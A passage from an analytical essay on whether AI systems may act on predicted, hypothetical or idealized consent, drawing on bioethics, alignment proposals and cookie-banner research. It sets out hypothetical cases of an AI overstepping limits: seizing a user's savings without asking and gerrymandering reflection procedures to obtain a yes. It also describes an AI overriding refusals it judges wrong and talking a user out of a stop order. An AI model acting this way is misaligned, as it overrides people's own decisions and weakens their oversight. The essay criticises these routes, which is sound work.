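Under this rule, the system never has to ask for consent. Ruth might find out that it controls her savings only when she next tries to use them, and it would still have complied with the rule. An auditor would have no token of consent to examine, only the system's prediction that she would have agreed. Ruth also loses the chance to object or phone her sister, which even a badly designed requirement of actual consent would give her, because the system would have to tell her what it proposed to do.

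Somebody also has to choose the conditions *C*. Suppose if the system asked Ruth tonight whether it could take over her accounts, she would refuse, because she has always managed them herself. If it had first run them for three months at no charge, she would agree, because she would be out of practice and enjoying her free evenings. If a neighbour had first shown her how to set up reminders for her bills, she would refuse and use the reminders instead.

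All three predictions can be true of Ruth on the same evening, with the same commitments. None of the conditions is absurd, since people often try a service before deciding on it and it is sensible to find out about alternatives. A system seeking control of her savings can choose the three-month trial as its condition and accurately report that she would consent, without giving her the trial.

The conditions can also include the wording of the question. In the earlier example, Ruth would have said yes to ten of 1,000 truthful scripts, so "She would agree if we asked her" is true only for those ten. Under an actual-consent rule, a system at least has to find one of the ten and use it. Under a hypothetical-consent rule, it only has to know that one exists.

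A stricter rule could require that Ruth would agree under every reasonable wording and in every ordinary mood. That would rule out relying on the chosen script or the chosen evening. It would also block many things she wants, because people's answers vary for trivial reasons. Someone would still have to decide which wordings are reasonable.

Enoch's account narrows the choice of conditions to those that bring out Ruth's deep commitments, but somebody has to decide which commitments are deep. Enoch notes that people may not want the state diagnosing its citizens in this way. A system with a stake in the answer would be an even worse choice, because it could dismiss her reluctance as anxiety about technology, like the fear of needles, and go ahead. And where Ruth's priorities are unsettled, there may be no deep commitment to find.

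### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors can't avoid these problems, because many of their patients are unable to answer. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions arise. Most people never write an advance directive stating which treatments they would want, so the decision usually falls to a surrogate, often a relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, which bioethicists call *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that following that decision is right. Measurements of accuracy test only the factual part.

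Surrogates are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a review of 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined emergencies and illnesses, and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Over 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them. One reason may be that surrogates draw on their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study of decisions for people with dementia that suggests they do.

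Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent.

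This result encouraged proposals for a *patient preference predictor*, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. According to Funer and Hempeler, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested three possible uses for such a prediction in 2014. It could be a topic for discussion, a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that holds unless there is compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values. The strong default comes close to letting the program decide. Others have gone further and proposed that an "autonomy algorithm" should make the decision when a patient has no legal surrogate.

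Critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from age, sex and religion doesn't respect the patient as an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing. Doctors could use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what the patient would want.

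Nobody has yet published a full test of that design, but simpler predictors exist. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6 percent of the time and were more accurate than the participants' own partners. Two of the researchers had earlier criticized the personalized predictor.

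Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 artificial patients based on the real choices of cancer survivors. Each question offered two treatments that differed in things like expected survival and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, the model predicted the other 20 with about 70 percent accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than chance.

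In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) hope for accuracy of something like 85 percent, which they say would be much better than most surrogates. They take the figure from an earlier version of the interview study by Park and colleagues described in the previous section. But it is a scaled score, while the surrogates' 68 percent is raw accuracy. The comparable raw figure is 72.8 percent, and that was for survey questions about social attitudes. Language models may well overtake surrogates, but the existing evidence suggests a modest lead.

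### When most predicted yeses are wrong

Even a real accuracy of 85 percent would be a poor basis for drastic action. Take 2,000 people and a proposal that 5 percent of them, or 100 people, would accept. Suppose a predictor is right 85 percent of the time, both for people who would accept and for people who would refuse. It correctly marks 85 of the 100 as consenting, but also wrongly marks 285 of the other 1,900. Of the 370 people it marks, only 85, or about 23 percent, would accept.

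A system acting on these predictions would impose the proposal on 285 people who would have refused it. Its developers could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 85 percent. They could raise that to 95 percent by predicting that everyone will refuse.

The same predictor works very well for a proposal that 95 percent of people would accept. It would mark 1,630 people as consenting, and 1,615 of them, or 99 percent, would actually agree. That is why doctors can reasonably presume consent to a life-saving transfusion. For the proposal that only 5 percent would accept, the predictor would need to be 95 percent accurate to be right about half of the people it marked as consenting, and about 99.7 percent accurate to be right about 95 percent of them. Having an AI alter one's character is presumably closer to the unpopular proposal than to the transfusion.

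A predictor can reduce these errors by marking only the people it is surest about. If it marked 40 of the 100 willing people and 19 of the unwilling ones, 68 percent of the people it marked would be willing. But the other 60 willing people would miss something they would have accepted. A system rewarded for acting would have an incentive to mark people it is less sure about.

Human surrogates make the same kind of error. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and the companions they named as surrogates. None of the patients were there for a stroke. Patient and surrogate separately made choices about the patient's treatment for an imagined stroke.

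| Option | Patients who wanted it | Surrogates who chose it | Surrogates' yeses that matched the patient's | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 195 | 195 | 191 (98%) | 96% |
| Clot-removal procedure instead of the drug | 19 | 11 | 2 (18%) | 87% |
| Standard clinical trial instead of the drug | 43 | 27 | 9 (33%) | 74% |
| Trial that shifts patients toward the better treatment | 116 | 100 | 57 (57%) | 49% |

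For the clot-removal procedure, surrogates and patients agreed 87 percent of the time, but almost all of that agreement came from pairs in which both said no. When a surrogate said yes, the patient had usually refused, though only eleven surrogates said yes, which is too few to give a precise rate. The surrogates rated their certainty that they had matched the patient at 8 out of 10 on average, so their confidence would not have revealed the mismatches.

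### Would an accurate prediction be enough?

Some critics of preference predictors would object even if the predictions were nearly always right. Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive is stronger evidence than a prediction, because the patient actually formed and stated the preference, and that it is also an act of will. They quote the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes a directive makes a decision for others to carry out, whereas inferring the same preference from her emails only provides information about her. This is close to Dworkin's objection, and Enoch would agree with it as far as sovereignty is concerned.

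Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a different objection to the personalized predictor. If a patient's messages contain statements that bear on the decision, doctors and relatives would do better to read them, because training a model on them strips out who she was talking to, how long ago it was and whether she was joking. If they contain none, the model relies on patterns from the general population and may present the result in the patient's own voice. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

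The dilemma seems too simple, because many weak clues can together support a conclusion that no single quotation supports. None of the 28 choices that Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 stated the answer to a new question, but together they helped the model predict it. Still, relatives would have trouble telling such a conclusion from a guess, and the search tool would be much easier to check.

Earp and colleagues answer most of their critics by comparing the predictor with present practice, in which surrogates also misremember and guess, and some patients have no surrogate. They want the predictor to be optional and to inform human decisions rather than replace them. Surrogates seem to want this too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using one, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it.

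The hardest problem is checking the predictions. As Earp and colleagues point out, an incapacitated patient can't confirm what she would have said, and if she recovers, her answer may have changed. The best available test is to ask healthy people about imagined cases and compare their answers with the predictions. But Earp and colleagues also say that the predictor should aim at treatment that fits a person's deeper values, not at the choice she would make, so it should not reject injections merely because she was terrified of needles. By that standard, a prediction that contradicts what someone says may be right or wrong, and the proposed test doesn't show which.

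This aim fits Enoch's idea of nonalienation, and for an unconscious patient it is probably the best anyone can do. She can't exercise her sovereignty, and the realistic alternative to the program's prediction is a relative's. But Ruth is awake, so a prediction about her would replace her own answer.

### Simulated agreement in AI design

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should use predicted agreement much more widely. They start from contractualism, the view that people should act on the agreements they would reach under fair conditions. Since nobody can gather everyone affected before every decision, they propose that an AI approximate the agreement by the least demanding method that is good enough. It can follow a rule in routine cases, but in unusual or important ones it can simulate a negotiation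 among the people concerned, and sometimes it should get those people to actually negotiate.

In one example, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file on a shared drive when nobody can reach the collaborator. A rule about other people's property forbids this. If the agent simulates a negotiation, it might conclude that the collaborator would waive the rule because opening the file would benefit everyone, including the collaborator.

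Levine and colleagues tested four ways of instructing models on 240 cases of this sort. In half of the cases, following the rule gave the same answer as the simulated negotiation, and all four approaches did almost perfectly. The researchers designed the other half so that breaking a rule would benefit everybody. On these, models told to follow rules did badly, while models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but wrote the longest answers. Models told to first choose a method fell in between, keeping most of the accuracy with shorter answers.

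Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using the ideal contractualist solution as the standard, and did not ask any real file owners. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models agreed with the researchers about what absent people would accept. The researchers acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs and cases more like those AI agents meet in practice. They also say more work is needed to confirm that the extra computation caused the extra accuracy, and they leave open when a system should stop simulating people and consult them.

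One version of their proposal puts the choice of method into a formula. The system picks the method with the highest expected value of

*(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N) − cost of the method*

Multiplying people's gains favours arrangements that leave nobody out, because the product is zero if anyone gains nothing. Computation and the effort of getting information from people count as drawbacks, so asking someone is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the decision.

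Suppose, as a simplification, that opening the file is worth 10 points if the owner would agree and −10 if she would not. A system that puts the chance of her agreement at 95 percent expects 9 points from opening it without asking (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10). If it asks first and obeys a refusal, it expects 9.5 points, so asking is worthwhile only if the act of asking loses less than half a point. At 99 percent, the benefit of asking falls to a tenth of a point. The more confident the system is in its predictions, the less it expects to gain by asking, even if that confidence is misplaced.

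The formula has no separate term for the owner's final say. Levine and colleagues could reply that her gains and losses can include how much she minds not being asked. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which an absent colleague would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent someone taking it without asking. A system that knew this could count the resentment as a loss. But it would still weigh the predicted objection against predicted benefits, and large enough benefits would outweigh the objection.

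A designer who wanted to protect sovereignty could instead set a fixed rule for when the system must ask, rather than let it calculate whether to. The system would rely on simulated agreement only when it couldn't reach the person in time, and it would have to prefer steps that the person could later undo. This rule would permit the transfusion and perhaps opening the file, but it wouldn't let a system take over Ruth's savings based on a prediction, because the system could ask her.

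## Idealized consent: acting on what a better-informed self would say

A doctor who imagines what an unconscious patient would say if awake leaves the patient's values as they are. Idealized consent usually changes more about the person. To find out whether an idealized Ruth would let the system run her savings, someone starts with a model of Ruth as she is, without involving the real Ruth. They add the facts she lacks, such as how the arrangement worked out for other people, and remove her mistakes in reasoning, perhaps a habit of underestimating familiar risks. They then give her time to reflect, including on what sort of person she wants to be, and only then ask the question.

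People make small corrections to each other's requests without noticing. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. A friend who hands him box A follows his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what he would choose if he knew better. Few people would object to giving Fred the diamond. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning holds when the correction covers everything a person might learn or become.

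### From a person's good to permission

Philosophers have mostly used idealized selves to explain what is good for someone. On Peter Railton's account, as summarised in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), something is good for a person if their fully informed self, thinking about their actual situation, would want them to want it. The ideal self acts as an adviser rather than a model to copy, so a fully informed Ruth, who would already know when her electricity bill was due, could still want the real Ruth to have a reminder. Michael Smith similarly proposed that people have reason to do what a fully rational version of themselves would advise.

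Neither account is a theory of permission. Ruth's ideal self may want her to have a tooth out, but the dentist still has to ask Ruth. An idealized-consent rule needs the further premise that the ideal self's consent can replace the actual person's. Smith's view makes that premise harder to defend, because he expected fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in given circumstances. If he was right, any fully rational person could give the consent, and it is hard to see what would make it Ruth's.

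From the start, Yudkowsky's proposal was for a superintelligent AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, the AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, for example, but disagree about pizza toppings. The proposal doesn't guarantee individual consent. Yudkowsky deliberately left open whether people could sometimes affect one another without it, because he thought a total ban would destroy too much of human life. A rule based on Ruth's extrapolated wishes alone would also lose the safeguard of agreement among billions of people.

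Yudkowsky considered how far a helper may depart from what someone says. His term *distance* means roughly how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once the wish was explained. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought humans should keep to short distances with one another, because they predict badly and like to meddle. If Fred tells a human helper, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should accept his answer. But Yudkowsky thought an AI powerful enough to grant dangerous wishes called for different precautions, and he didn't treat Fred's protest as equally final in that case.

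One of those precautions was to be more cautious about acting on a distant future self's yes than on its no. If people's very remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing ones. He later treated these rules as optional, because they might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. Still, the asymmetry suits consent well. A system could be required to get Ruth's actual yes and also to hold back if it expected her better-informed self to object, so that the ideal self could block an intervention but never authorize one.

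### Can one self judge every life?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the ideal self may have no authority over the person it is supposed to advise. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains that an adviser may need emotional capacities the person lacks to fully understand that person's options. A blunt man's adviser, for example, has to feel some sympathy for the man's friends to grasp how his remarks hurt them. But the man may not care what a more sympathetic version of himself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

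Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's motives include their personal ideals. If the blunt man wishes he were kinder, his sympathetic adviser's advice reflects a motive he already has. This is a good answer for people who have the relevant ideal, but it gives the system no authority over Ruth if she has never wanted to be the sort of person who would hand over her savings.

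Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Some choices are between lives that would give a person different sensibilities, such as a life of close attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so adaptable that it had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks she shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her objection applies to *full* information, so an account that gave the person only what they were capable of knowing might avoid it.

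David Sobel developed a related problem in 1994. As the online writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, an ideal self has to judge many possible lives, and some of what matters about a life can be learned only by living it. If the ideal Ruth lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all, she can't experience a life of never having handled money, because she remembers handling it. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each one properly, but the selves who lived them may rank the lives differently, and it isn't clear whose ranking should count.

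Sobel also suggested that an ideal self might find the actual person so pathetic that it wished them dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating an idealized judge too much like a human being. That reply may be fair in a debate about theories of well-being. But under a consent rule, the ideal self's wish would permit someone to act on it.

The best reply to Sobel is that the judge need not be perfect. Gwern argues that almost any moral theory would fail if it had to give infallible verdicts. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, would have the ideal self compare lives in pairs and keep score, and he accepts that the resulting ranking would be accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denied that the judge has to live a life to assess it. These replies may be enough to defend the idea that better-informed judgments are usually better. They help a consent rule less, because a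 rough ranking can put two lives in the wrong order, and the person then undergoes an intervention they never agreed to.

### What gives the ideal self authority

In a 2005 passage that a commenter on Gwern's post quotes, Enoch asks why anyone should idealize at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a good battery helps the watch show it correctly. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and a fresh battery would be no improvement. Philosophers who define a person's good by an ideal self's attitudes usually treat those attitudes like the reading in the second case, as what makes things good for the person. Enoch asks what adding information and removing errors is then supposed to improve.

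One answer treats the ideal self as a way of finding things out. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* read Yudkowsky's proposal this way, as a method for getting reliable advice rather than a definition of the good. This reading restores the reason for checking the battery, but it also makes the ideal Ruth's yes evidence of what Ruth wants. Evidence that someone would like her fence painted isn't permission to paint it. In another answer, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. If so, some kinds of idealization may be better justified than others.

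Joe Carlsmith, whose work on idealized values Byrnes cites, finds no procedure for idealizing values that has a special claim to be the right one. Human values are made up of conflicting wishes and intuitions. Idealization is supposed to make them consistent, but full information doesn't settle how. Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. The change might be an insight or a kind of brainwashing. Afterwards he would call it an insight, but he can predict that now without being persuaded that it is one.

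Carlsmith considers letting people choose the procedure for idealizing them. But they may be as divided about that as about everything else, and nothing could then show that they had chosen badly. Letting their idealized selves choose is circular, because idealizing them already requires a procedure. Looking for a procedure that its own results endorse doesn't help either, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well say that the brainwashing had shown them the truth.

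In reply, a defender can hope that reasonable ways of idealizing a person will give the same answer often enough. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible for some questions, since none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks. Where his ideal selves disagree, he treats them as advisers whom he can follow or ignore. That is sensible for decisions about his own life, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to intervene, because he is free to ignore the adviser who said yes.

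### The same facts in two orders

A rule that accepted idealized consent would have this form:

*The asker may do action a to person p if p would answer yes after idealization procedure I.*

Procedure *I* includes a list of facts, an order for presenting them, a view of which attitudes are errors, and a point at which to stop and ask. If the rule leaves these choices to the asker, the asker can pick whichever options produce the answer it wants.

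Suppose Ruth's attitude to handing over her savings is a number that starts at zero, and she agrees if it ends up positive. She has four facts to learn. The arrangement would free up her evenings (+4) and end her late fees (+2), but she would lose the skill of managing money (−5), and taking back control would involve a lot of paperwork (−2). Suppose also that a fact counts half as much if it goes against the way she is already leaning. For example, hearing about the free evenings first might remind her of the choir she gave up, and she might then mind losing the skill less because she could go back to singing.

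| Facts learned | Advantages first | Drawbacks first |
|---|---|---|
| One | Free evenings: +4 | Lost skill: −5 |
| Two | No late fees: +6 | Paperwork: −7 |
| Three | Lost skill: +3.5 | Free evenings: −5 |
| Four | Paperwork: +2.5 | No late fees: −4 |

Both versions of Ruth know the same four facts, but one agrees and the other refuses. She could learn the facts in 24 different orders, of which 11 lead her to agree and 13 to refuse. Her answer also depends on how many facts she has learned. If she learned about the late fees, then the lost skill, then the free evenings, she would agree after one fact, refuse after two and agree again after three.

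A defender could call the halving a bias and remove it. At full weight the four facts add up to −1, so Ruth refuses whatever order they come in. This correction is right if she is just paying less attention to unwelcome facts. But thinking about the choir may have changed how much she cares about her evenings. Restoring the original weights would then undo part of her reflection, and someone would have to justify preferring her earlier values to her later ones.

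A stricter rule could require a yes in every order, like the earlier idea of requiring one under every reasonable wording. That would protect Ruth here, but it would also block many things people want, as the earlier rule would, and the asker could still leave awkward facts off the list. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes simulating many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting some of them vote and make trades. If all 24 versions of Ruth voted, the arrangement would lose by 13 to 11. If the system excluded the six that begin with the lost skill, perhaps because that seemed too gloomy a place to start, it would win by 11 to 7.

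### A verdict Ruth cannot check

If the system tells Ruth that she would agree after ideal reflection, she has no good way to dispute it. If she says she disagrees now, the system can answer that she hasn't learned enough yet. If she says its reasoning makes no sense to her, it can answer that this is expected at her current level of understanding. Either answer might be true, but a system that had chosen its reflection procedure to produce her agreement could give the same answers.

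Yudkowsky worried that programmers would keep trying procedures until they liked the result, which he called gerrymandering. He would have allowed them about three tries, and was extremely reluctant to let them go through sixteen. If one defensible procedure in ten would produce a yes, and the results are independent, the chance of getting at least one yes is 27 percent with three tries and 81 percent with sixteen. But a limit on tries works only if someone can count them, and a system can test procedures on a model of Ruth without telling anyone.

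He also considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve it or stop it. He saw a serious drawback in this, because a horrified reaction can mean that people have improved. Many Americans of 1800, for example, would have been horrified by interracial marriage in the America of 2000. This is a real objection to giving people today a veto over humanity's moral future. Applied to consent, a Last Judge would make Ruth the judge of her own extrapolation. The objection is weaker there, because she is entitled to refuse a plan for her own savings even if she is wrong.

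Shemmer suggests a limit that could make the ideal self's advice easier to check. He argues that an informed self can reasonably want a person to want something only if that person could rationally come to want it, which depends on what the informed self could reliably convey. On this view, advice to Ruth can't depend on knowledge she could never take in. But if the system can explain its reasons to her, it can usually do so and ask for her answer. Idealized consent would then be useful mainly when there is no time to explain. The system would also have to accept a refusal, since otherwise it could keep trying explanations until one persuaded her.

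### When refusing would be wrong

David Estlund's theory of *normative consent*, from *Democratic Authority* (2008), depends even less on what the person thinks. Most people accept that consent can be null, for example when given at gunpoint. Estlund argues that a refusal can be null too. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger after a plane crash to follow her instructions so that they can help the injured, and the passenger refuses. Estlund holds that if it was wrong to refuse, the refusal has no effect, and the passenger is under the attendant's authority as though he had agreed.

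Enoch thinks this version is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument because its hypothetical conditions are themselves moral. If the needs of the injured make it wrong to refuse, those needs may already explain why the passenger has to help, without mention of consent.

Now suppose an AI system is convinced that it would be wrong for Ruth to refuse to give a third of her savings to a charity that would save several lives. If wrongful refusals never counted, the system could transfer the money over her objection, without predicting her answer or knowing anything about her commitments. Another system, convinced that parents should leave their money to their children, could use the same rule to stop her from giving any of it away. Under this rule, a system would have to respect fewer refusals the more confident it was in its ethics.

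Estlund's theory doesn't go that far, because it concerns authority, the power to put someone under a duty. A passenger who has a duty to carry bandages hasn't given anyone permission to operate on him. In ordinary morality, many refusals are also binding even when they are wrong. A man who refuses out of spite to lend his neighbour a ladder behaves badly, but the neighbour still isn't allowed to take it.

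Estlund also denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. He requires that the justification for authority be acceptable from every qualified point of view. A system acting on a disputed moral theory would usually fail that test, but only if someone other than the system decides which points of view are qualified.

### Long reflection as a test for manipulation

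The idealized self could also be used more modestly, to help decide whether Ruth's actual yes is valid. Byrnes considers distinguishing counsel from manipulation by whether an AI moves a person toward or away from what she would eventually conclude alone, with unlimited time and good circumstances for reflection. Tarsney's standard, described earlier, is similar but less extreme, since it relies on available information and enough time to think.

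This baseline has a clear advantage over Harms's stopgap, which compares people's values with what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Under it, an AI could teach Ruth philosophy, or tell her something that changed her life, without counting as a manipulator, provided she would eventually have come to hold the same values.

But the test depends only on where an influence leads, not on how it works. Taken literally, it would classify a lie as counsel if the lie moved Ruth toward the right conclusion. The problem of order also applies to this test. If Ruth's reflection could end in either answer, telling her about the free evenings moves her toward one possible conclusion and away from the other, so the test would classify the same true remark as both counsel and manipulation.

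Byrnes thinks the proposal is worth considering but has several doubts, which he says he hasn't thought through at length. He asks whether reflection has a well-defined result, and whether a person given infinite time would go mad. If so, someone has to choose an earlier stopping point. He also wonders what fraction of people would end up with true beliefs. If someone would reason their way into a lasting false belief, an AI that told them the truth would count as manipulating them under this test.

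Byrnes also asks whether such an AI would be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. If Ruth ordered it to stop and it expected her to regret the order after long reflection, it would have a reason to talk her out of it, and could regard this as advice. He doesn't know how to train the brain-like AI he studies to have such an abstract motive.

He suspects that the baseline may be less a definition of manipulation than a different goal for AI, closer to having it learn and pursue what people ideally value. If a rule required Ruth's actual yes but used this baseline to judge whether the system obtained it properly, the system could work out what her ideal self would say and steer her to that answer by any effective means. Her yes would be valid under the rule, even though the decision came from the system's model of her ideal self.

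## Disclosure, consent screens and comprehension checks

A rule that requires Ruth's own consent can add procedures to make sure she knows what she is agreeing to. Disclosure rules list the facts the asker must state. A consent screen records her choice, and a comprehension check tests whether she understood the facts. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so these procedures use evidence an inspector can see instead, such as a document, a click or a score.

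### Terms that nobody reads

Most online consent follows a doctrine called "notice and choice", which Singh traces to 1967 work on privacy. Under it, a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. Singh thinks the doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. The company carries out both steps itself, so it can comply even if nobody reads the notice.

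For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Under its terms of service, NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and users would pay with their first-born child. About 93 percent of the students agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses. Reading the terms would have taken at least 15 minutes, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

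Skipping the terms can be reasonable. No court would enforce the clause about children, and people may assume that somebody would have complained if a popular website's terms were outrageous. But then their agreement shows only that they trust the website, or trust the law to protect them from it. The few students who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. Reading may have changed their minds, or cautious people may be more likely both to read and to decline.

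### What European law asks of a click

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets a much higher standard on paper, requiring consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains what this means for cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to let a website store tracking files on their devices.

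Consent is unambiguous only if the visitor does something clear, such as pressing a button. Scrolling down the page or leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count. Consent is specific only if it covers particular purposes, and informed only if the website names every organisation that will process the data. Regulators have said that a banner breaks the rules if it makes "agree" more prominent than "reject", because consent is then not fully free. The website has to be able to show that it obtained valid consent, which gives it a strong reason to collect tokens of consent.

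Nouwens and colleagues used software to test consent banners against three conditions: the visitor has to take a clear action, refusing everything has to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. They chose conditions that software can check, which excludes whether a visitor felt free or understood anything. In September 2019, they examined 680 popular UK websites whose banners came from the five largest suppliers, and 11.8 percent met all three conditions. Half had no button for refusing everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. The researchers regard 11.8 percent as a maximum, since a banner could meet their conditions and still break the law in ways their software couldn't detect.

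In one experiment, forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page of the pop-up raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were few and mostly well educated, but each of them saw all the designs being compared, so differences between people can't explain the effect. The layout therefore determined about one answer in five, though the experiment doesn't show which design came closest to what participants wanted.

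Hardly anyone gave specific consent in the legal sense. Of 1,280 answers, 17 selected particular purposes or companies. Informed consent would also have taken a long time. Websites that listed their partner companies typically named 315, and where websites described these companies, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, or 32 minutes of reading. Someone who visited ten new websites a day would spend more than five hours a day reading such descriptions.

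*Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study in which 68 percent of visitors ignored or closed the cookie banner, 25.4 percent accepted all cookies and 5.3 percent rejected them all. A website with these results could truthfully report that 83 percent of the people who chose between accepting all and rejecting all had accepted (25.4 ÷ 30.7), although only about a quarter of all visitors had.

### After the fines

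Regulators have since fined several large companies, including Google ($170 million) and Facebook ($68 million). In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) examined 14,000 websites in 2025 and found no banners that offered only an "accept" button, which they think is due to such fines. But in their European sample, refusing took more effort than accepting on 61 percent of banners, and about 8 percent asked visitors to pay to refuse.

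Of the European websites with banners, 44 percent set cookies before the visitor had chosen anything, and 23 percent still set them after a refusal. These figures may include some cookies that need no consent, such as those that keep a visitor logged in. In 2024, Bouhoula and colleagues looked for cookies used for advertising or for analysing visitors' behaviour on about 97,000 EU websites. According to *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), 65.4 percent of the websites that let visitors refuse set such cookies anyway. The methods and samples differ too much to say which refusal figure is closer to the truth, but either one means that millions of refusals had little effect, and clearer banners wouldn't change that.

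Singh and colleagues tested whether cookie banners inform people by searching them for a plain-language explanation of what cookies are. They used a list of twelve phrases, such as "cookies are small text files", and 99 percent of the European banners contained none of them. A website could meet this test in letter only by pasting in one of the phrases, which would leave its visitors about as well informed as before.

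In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to obey a signal from the visitor's browser. Luis Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that national governments agreed in October 2026 on a position that would drop this requirement, exempt six purposes from consent, and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law yet, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. Nineteen organisations and other supporters called on the EU to "kill the cookie banner" in noyb's *Open Letter*, and Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that they want lawmakers to keep the Commission's plan.

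The browser signal would limit an asker's influence more than the four-month wait, because people would answer once, at a time they chose, and no website would control the wording. Under the four-month wait, the website still controls the question and only has to ask it less often. If Ruth had a 5 percent chance of accepting each request, as in the earlier example of repeated asking, a website that asked every four months would have about a 79 percent chance of getting a yes within ten years (1 − 0.95^30). The earlier system, which asked daily, reached that level in about a month. But the signal would also be a very general answer, since someone who refuses all tracking in advance can't take the particular website into account, and the law requires consent to be specific.

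### Permission prompts in AI agents

Many AI agents already prompt users for consent before each step of a task, such as editing a file or sending a message. The decisions are usually small, but some people face hundreds of them a day.

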